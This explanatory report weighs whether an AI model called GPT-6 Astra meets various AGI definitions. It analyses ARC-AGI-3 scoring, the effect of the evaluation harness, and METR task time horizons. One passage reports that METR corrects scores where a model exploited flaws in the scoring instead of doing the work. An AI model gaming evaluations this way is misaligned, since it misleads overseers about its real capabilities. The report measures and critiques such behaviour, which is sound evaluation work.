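The definitions above all measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that this confuses skill with intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A person who plays chess well after a hundred games has shown more intelligence by this definition than a program that needed millions of games to play equally well.

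Astra does best by this definition. It nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, at least with the more favorable harness, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures a very specific part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means no single test will ever be enough.

The count of actions also captures only part of Chollet's definition, because it starts when the game starts, while his definition takes earlier learning into account. OpenAI had already trained Astra on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, along with an unknown number of practice tasks. People also start with years of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and researchers have no agreed way to compare that background with a model's training. Chollet's definition has no pass mark either, so Astra's result can show that a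 model learns some new things quickly, but not that it qualifies as AGI.

### The Marcus–Brundage list

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote a definition in the form of a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
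2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
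9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel caliber.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of general ability. Developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

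Forrester's criticism that this list is closer to superintelligence is largely fair. Marcus and Brundage themselves say that ordinary adults could be expected to do four of the tasks and experts another two, while the last four test the limits of the most proficient people. A system needs at least two of those last four to reach eight. It is hard to think of anyone who could do eight of the tasks, since that person would have to be, for example, a lawyer, a skilled programmer and a prize-winning novelist who also formalizes proofs.

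Still, the list works reasonably well for the purpose Marcus and Brundage intended. If a system passed eight tasks, few people would deny that it was general. Failing the test shows much less, because a system could be as capable as any human and still fail. The AGI Society notes that Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. The criteria show that Huang's claim lacked one very demanding kind of evidence, but they don't show that Astra isn't AGI.

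No panel has judged Astra on the ten tasks, and OpenAI's benchmarks match them only loosely. The model's success at ARC-AGI-3 makes the video-game task look achievable, although the task covers "almost any" game and the benchmark uses small ones. OpenAI also used Astra to formalize and verify its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is an impressive example of the tenth task, but the bet's rules require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. People would have to read the model's books and screenplays to judge whether they are of Pulitzer or Oscar caliber.

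Marcus expected slower progress. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the list by the end of 2025.

### Results from several systems

The Navier–Stokes solution does not show that Astra can do the ninth task, because OpenAI credits it to a more capable internal model. The AGI Society uses this as its main example of a common mistake, which is to combine the achievements of different AI systems and conclude that AI in general can do nearly everything. Different systems have solved research problems, driven cars and controlled robots, but the AGI Society says Astra does not necessarily have all these abilities.

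Combining the best benchmark scores from different models would also describe a model that does not exist. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench by 41.4% to 31.4%, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, by 57.2% to 65.0%. The AGI Society's comparison partly has this problem too. It has no Astra results for Turing's test or for a test that asks a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, so it uses evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra is likely to do at least as well as those models, but that is an assumption.

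The warning could eventually matter less if companies connect their models. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to test the whole system, which might include other AI models as well as tools. If a user could give any task to one product and it reliably passed the task to the right model, there would be little reason to insist that a single model do everything. The combined product would then have to succeed as a whole, including on jobs that need several abilities at once, which adding up the models' separate successes doesn't test.

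### An average or the weakest ability?

Two people who agree on all of Astra's scores could still disagree about whether it is AGI if one judges it by its average result and the other by its worst. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for using the worst result in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, saying that the "floor" of a system's general ability determines its level of AGI.

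Their worked example shows how an average can mislead. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which put it 1.99 standard deviations above average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it was 1.02 standard deviations below. The two results average 0.49, which makes the model look better than people overall, though it was worse than most people at the puzzles. They measure unevenness, or jaggedness, by the spread of the results, which was 1.50 for this model and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

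Weak spots can also disappear quickly. Astra's reported 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would put it about 1.5 standard deviations above the same human average. A definition based on the weakest ability therefore has to be updated often, or critics will keep citing failures that developers have fixed.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise, a family of averages that penalize severe weaknesses to different degrees. One is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for memory storage. If it had earned 1 of the 10 points for storage, its geometric mean would be about 49%, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean can therefore depend heavily on how the memory tests are graded.

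A strict rule about the weakest ability also gives the wrong answer for people. Someone who is blind or deaf would score very low in one of the ten categories but still has general intelligence, and can usually find another way to do most of the same intellectual work. A model's weakness should likewise count according to how much it prevents the model from doing. By that standard, poor musical judgment hardly matters, but an inability to learn over weeks matters a great deal because so many jobs depend on it. This is a good reason to prefer ten separate scores to any single number, and to check them against real tasks.

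### Have critics moved the threshold?

Researchers have sometimes rejected a standard after models met it. Turing's test was the best-known standard for decades, and Morris and colleagues now reject it partly because modern models pass some versions of it. Their argument is good, since the test often shows how easily people are fooled, but it would have been more convincing if made before any machine passed.

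Marcus has endorsed both a very high standard for AGI and a more ordinary one. Morris and colleagues cite an early list of his with five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and formalizing proofs. His later list with Brundage drops only the cooking, which makes it easier for a system without a body, but it is also harder because it adds the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries. Ten months after that list, Marcus signed *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. A model might meet that definition long before it could meet the standard he set with Brundage.

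Defenders of AGI claims have changed the standard too. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economic performance, whereas Brockman now appeals to the judgment of people looking back. The written definitions are at least dated, so anyone can check a new claim against a threshold set before the model existed.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, with no human scores for comparison | Not shown, and probably not met |
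| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" (2023) | Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Far above this in mathematics, with few human comparisons elsewhere | Arguable if "most" means more than half; not shown if it means nearly all |
| Ten-ability score (2025) | 100%, with full marks in every ability | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% and a zero for memory storage | Probably not met |
| Chollet's learning efficiency (2019) | No fixed pass mark | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Strong result on one kind of task |
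| Marcus–Brundage list (2024) | Eight of ten tasks | No judged attempt | Undecided, and probably not met |

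## Can models learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as people?

The evidence that Astra learns new skills efficiently, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, comes almost entirely from ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on this benchmark. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97% and 100%. The models improved greatly, but part of the rise came from a change in the software around them.

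### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go," so that players would have to rely on basic ideas about objects, for example that they persist, can bounce off each other and can be inside or outside something. The game waits for the player to act, so quick reflexes don't help.

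A player therefore has to experiment, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and the later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

In ARC Prize's game cd82, the player controls a container that can hold paint, and a target pattern appears in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it. To win, the player has to realize that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, and turn it to match the target before dipping it. The hard part seems to be discovering how the game works. Of the 11 people who tried cd82, eight finished all six levels, and two never got past the second.

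Models failed at this step in the spring. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the game cd82, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified cd82 as games from its training data, including Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading color. In another game, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character. Misled by the win, it kept a version of this theory on the second level and never recovered.

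### The human baseline and the scoring rule

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, usually ten or more per game. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, and each person played a given game only once. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

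ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the 25 public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. Each level's baseline leaves out people who gave up on that level, so it is harder to match than a typical person's performance. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% is well above the average person at these games.

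The score for a level is the square of the ratio between the human baseline and the model's number of actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

Suppose people need 40 actions to complete a level. A model that takes 80 has a ratio of one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. A model that takes 20 has a ratio of 2, which would give 400%, but ARC Prize caps the score at 115%. (The formula in the technical paper would give 132%, because it caps the ratio before squaring it, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.) ARC Prize stops a model after 200 actions, five times the human number, because by then it could score no more than 4%.

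Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. If the baseline is 40 actions on every level and a model takes 20 on each of the first five but 80 on the last, it scores about 89% for the game, because the bonus from the early levels makes up for only part of the loss on the last. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average across games.

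Because the rule squares the ratio, it heavily penalizes extra actions. A model that completed every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%, so a model can succeed at many levels and still get a low score. However, the rule counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

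### The scores of 2026

ARC Prize takes its official scores from 55 unpublished games, which it calls "semi-private" because testing companies' models means sending the games through their servers. Until September, it ran official tests only with its own minimal software, now known as the Standard harness. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not name the harness. For Astra, the list shows the higher score, which came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves, so the later scores probably come from that harness too.

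| Month in 2026 | Model | Company | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.5% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.4% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | Standard |
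| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100% | Not stated |

The early improvements came partly from a better grasp of the rules. In one game, two objects move as mirror images of each other. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 stated this rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions and never stated the rule.

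Some developers' models haven't caught up. In September, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about 10%. A small model that Thinking Machines released in November scored only 2.6%. The same model scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, in which models infer a pattern from a few examples, so being good at those fixed puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at exploring a game.

### Why the harness changed the score

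OpenAI was puzzled in July when Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

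OpenAI changed both settings. Its version of the harness kept the reasoning from turn to turn and, when the record grew too long, summarized it (a method known as compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of a game that OpenAI showed on video, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

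The effect was even larger for Astra. At the maximum setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost about a third less, at $17,332. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised came from a slightly lower effort setting. ARC Prize does a single run at each setting, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance.

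Even Astra's lowest setting, "none," scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. Astra evidently had the ability to solve nearly all of these games but could not use it fully when it kept losing track of its own work.

ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It tests note-taking as well as learning, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays when it can use the memory features its developer built for it.

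The second number seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players kept their thoughts between moves, and a person who had to restart from brief notes every few seconds would surely do worse. Comparing two models requires testing both under the same conditions. But many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had done so itself. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

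Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's memory. The technical paper describes one that Duke University researchers built after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the first result came from the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet these conditions.

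The harness also makes it harder to tell when models became able to play these games well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 5, the July model that officially scored 30.2%, completed every level in a general-purpose harness. Outside teams can normally test only on the public games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the September leap may have looked more sudden than it was, because earlier models didn't have the same help with memory.

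### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought models would need more trial and error. This was true of programs that try moves blindly, but once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally used about as many actions as a person.

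The comparison may somewhat overstate Astra's efficiency relative to people. Testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they used, and they had about 20 minutes per game. They therefore had good reason to press a key and see what happened instead of stopping to calculate, while Astra could calculate at length before every move. The models didn't know how they would be scored either, so neither side was trying to save actions, but people had more reason to hurry. The result shows that Astra can learn a game from little experience of it, but provides less evidence about how much thinking it needs.

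People were also much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Model prices may fall, and neither figure measures effort alone, since Astra's cost includes a company's profit and the players were paid for their time. Still, Astra learned as efficiently as people only if efficiency means the number of actions.

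Astra's notes suggest how it managed with so few. In a game about adjusting the lengths of colored mechanisms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1," where 8 and 10 stand for colors. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in similar shorthand that it made up during the game. Other models had done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize still found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

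Opus 4.7 lacked this shorthand in cd82. It identified separate effects, whereas Astra wrote down how the parts of a game fit together and could predict the result of a move before making it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build explicit symbolic models of this kind, an approach he had advocated for almost a decade. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is.

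It is less clear whether earlier models had trouble learning the games or perceiving them. People see a colored picture, while the models receive each frame as text, with a value for each of 4,096 cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning. ARC Prize's technical paper argues that perception was not the limit, because some models could play certain games well once they had a suitable harness. That shows the text contains enough information, but models may still have difficulty reading it. Some of the rise in scores could come from models reading the grid better, which would be a real improvement, but a narrower one than better learning.

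### From the games to general intelligence

ARC Prize did not take Astra's result as proof of AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." ARC Prize may have led people to expect a different conclusion in the spring, when it published the human results and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two statements are consistent, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failure at simple games that people can learn is good evidence that a system doesn't meet that definition, but the games test too small a sample of human skills for success to show that it does.

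The games are also an unusual sample of tasks. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One careful observation can therefore establish a rule, whereas a new salesperson who loses a customer can't tell from one case whether the price, the pitch or the customer's mood was to blame. The games also have fixed goals, and finishing a level confirms that the player did something right. Much human work provides no such confirmation, and people may disagree about what counts as success. A typical attempt at a game took a person only seven or eight minutes, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can keep learning for months.

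Developers are also suspected of training their models on similar games. The technical paper explains how this can work even when the test is secret. A developer can have a model invent and solve tasks of the same type, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether on purpose or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning the benchmark or any colors, the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colors. The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning might explain Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3.

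ARC Prize tried to limit how much a model could gain from practicing on similar games. It built the hidden games around largely different mechanics from the public ones. It also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Memorized solutions would therefore be of little use, and practice would have to teach something broader, such as how to test one key at a time and revise a wrong theory. People presumably learn such habits from games too. But a model might have learned to use them only on small grid puzzles, which would fall far short of being able to learn any task.

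ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden games for signs that developers have tuned their models to the test, but outsiders can't conclude much from the gap without knowing what difference to expect from difficulty alone. ARC Prize's technical paper describes the public games as easier, whereas its current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol, with the official harness, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which fits the paper better than the policy.

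A better check would be a new kind of test that developers have had no chance to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in March, and models did poorly on it. Even in July, Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's better settings raised its score on the public games only to 38.3%. High scores on the old puzzles had not carried over to the new games. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmark could measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Strong results from the leading models on their first attempt at that benchmark would be much better evidence of general learning than another 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

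## How long a task can a model complete on its own?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person a few minutes, but most paid work takes much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon" to measure how well they complete longer tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a work week.

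Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many people who share METR's chart online take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

### Timing people and running models

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to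 another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest take about 30 hours.

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR sets the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.

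METR then has each model attempt every task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. Software scores the attempts. Staff also look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

The time horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, not by how long the model runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent might finish a four-hour task in one hour, or work on it all night and fail. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier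 ones.

### The formula

Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near 100% to near 0%. If p is the probability of success, t the human time and h the 50% horizon, then:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the odds. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.60. The log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

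Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Twelve hours is about 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over those doublings, so β is 1.39 ÷ 3.36, or about 0.41 per doubling. The model should therefore succeed at about 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The log-odds must rise by 4.60 from the 50% point, which takes about 11.1 halvings of the task's length, starting from 12 hours. The 19-second figure is an extrapolation far outside the data in the example, since it is more than 200 times shorter than the 80% horizon.

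Small changes in the assumptions also change it enormously. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve. If an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, its success rate halves with each additional 12 hours, and its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. (That curve would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, so it fits this example badly.)

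METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But the 50% horizon is a poor guide for the many jobs that require people to be right nearly every time.

A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success.

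### From 50 minutes to a work week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR revised the test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. On the revised test, horizons appeared to double every 131 days since 2023, instead of every 165, and every 89 days since 2024. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they can't confirm each other independently.

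The new version soon became too easy for the leading models as well. In January, Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, METR, which she had since joined, had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

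METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It covers publicly available models and abilities that matter for AI research. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

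| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
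| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not given | Faisal |

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. The new figure agrees fairly well with the earlier estimates. Astra came seven months after Opus 4.6, and a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours in that time. At the same rate, models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027, at least a year and a half before the earliest date in the original forecast.

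It is less clear whether progress sped up during 2026. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models, before their later training, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. METR calculates that the error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither METR's own index of general capability nor a similar index from the research group Epoch shows such an acceleration.

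Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5: models also differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise test scores without improving a model's predictions of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do while barely changing their prediction error. A sudden improvement in prediction is therefore weak evidence of a sudden improvement in the tasks a model can finish.

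### Tests of judgment

Most of METR's tasks can be checked automatically, but a researcher choosing what to study next has no such check and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. So METR included two kinds of task that depend on judgment in its November update.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. But models have improved at the task: METR rated recent ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." Both findings can be true if a design can be nearly acceptable in quality without being one that METR would run.

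METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. How far this puts models behind people depends on how METR would have judged people's designs. The models are far behind if METR would use a fair share of the designs that experienced researchers submit, but the gap may be small if it turns down nearly all first proposals. The staff were also judging usefulness for their own research, whose needs they presumably know better than any outsider.

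In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is more direct evidence of a weakness, because METR compared the models with people. The test also separates judging an argument from producing one. A model that writes a persuasive essay may still be poor at judging whether the reasoning is sound, which a researcher has to do when choosing between two promising ideas.

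METR used only a few tasks of this kind, so it is difficult to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that is hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results count against treating a week-long horizon as evidence of general ability, because an employee given a week usually has to decide what is worth doing as well as do it.

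### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this with METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. They then let the relationship between difficulty and human time bend to fit the data, as long as longer tasks did not become easier on average.

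Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR had assumed. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested how well their curve predicted results not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. On average, their curve did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates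 for those models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian still accept that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted a score for each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the plot nearly matched METR's chart after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore track the models' ability well even where its units are misleading.

METR had already tried more flexible curves in its research notes and found that they predicted no better than the simple one. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shape to all the models, which makes better use of limited data.

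Their result matters most for the future. When they wrote in October, the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and they saw no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising steadily for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. If it rises more steeply, a large improvement could look like a stall. METR's November update extends the test into this range, so a doubling from one week to two may not represent the same progress as a doubling from four hours to eight.

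### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics had already complained that a handful of tasks determined the results for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that then mattered most. One or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's time horizon, and a company could aim for them by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems.

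METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in January, which narrowed the interval around its estimate for Opus 4.5. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Paying skilled engineers to spend days on each task is expensive, and they often fail. In the original study, only 286 of 558 timed attempts on the main set of tasks succeeded.

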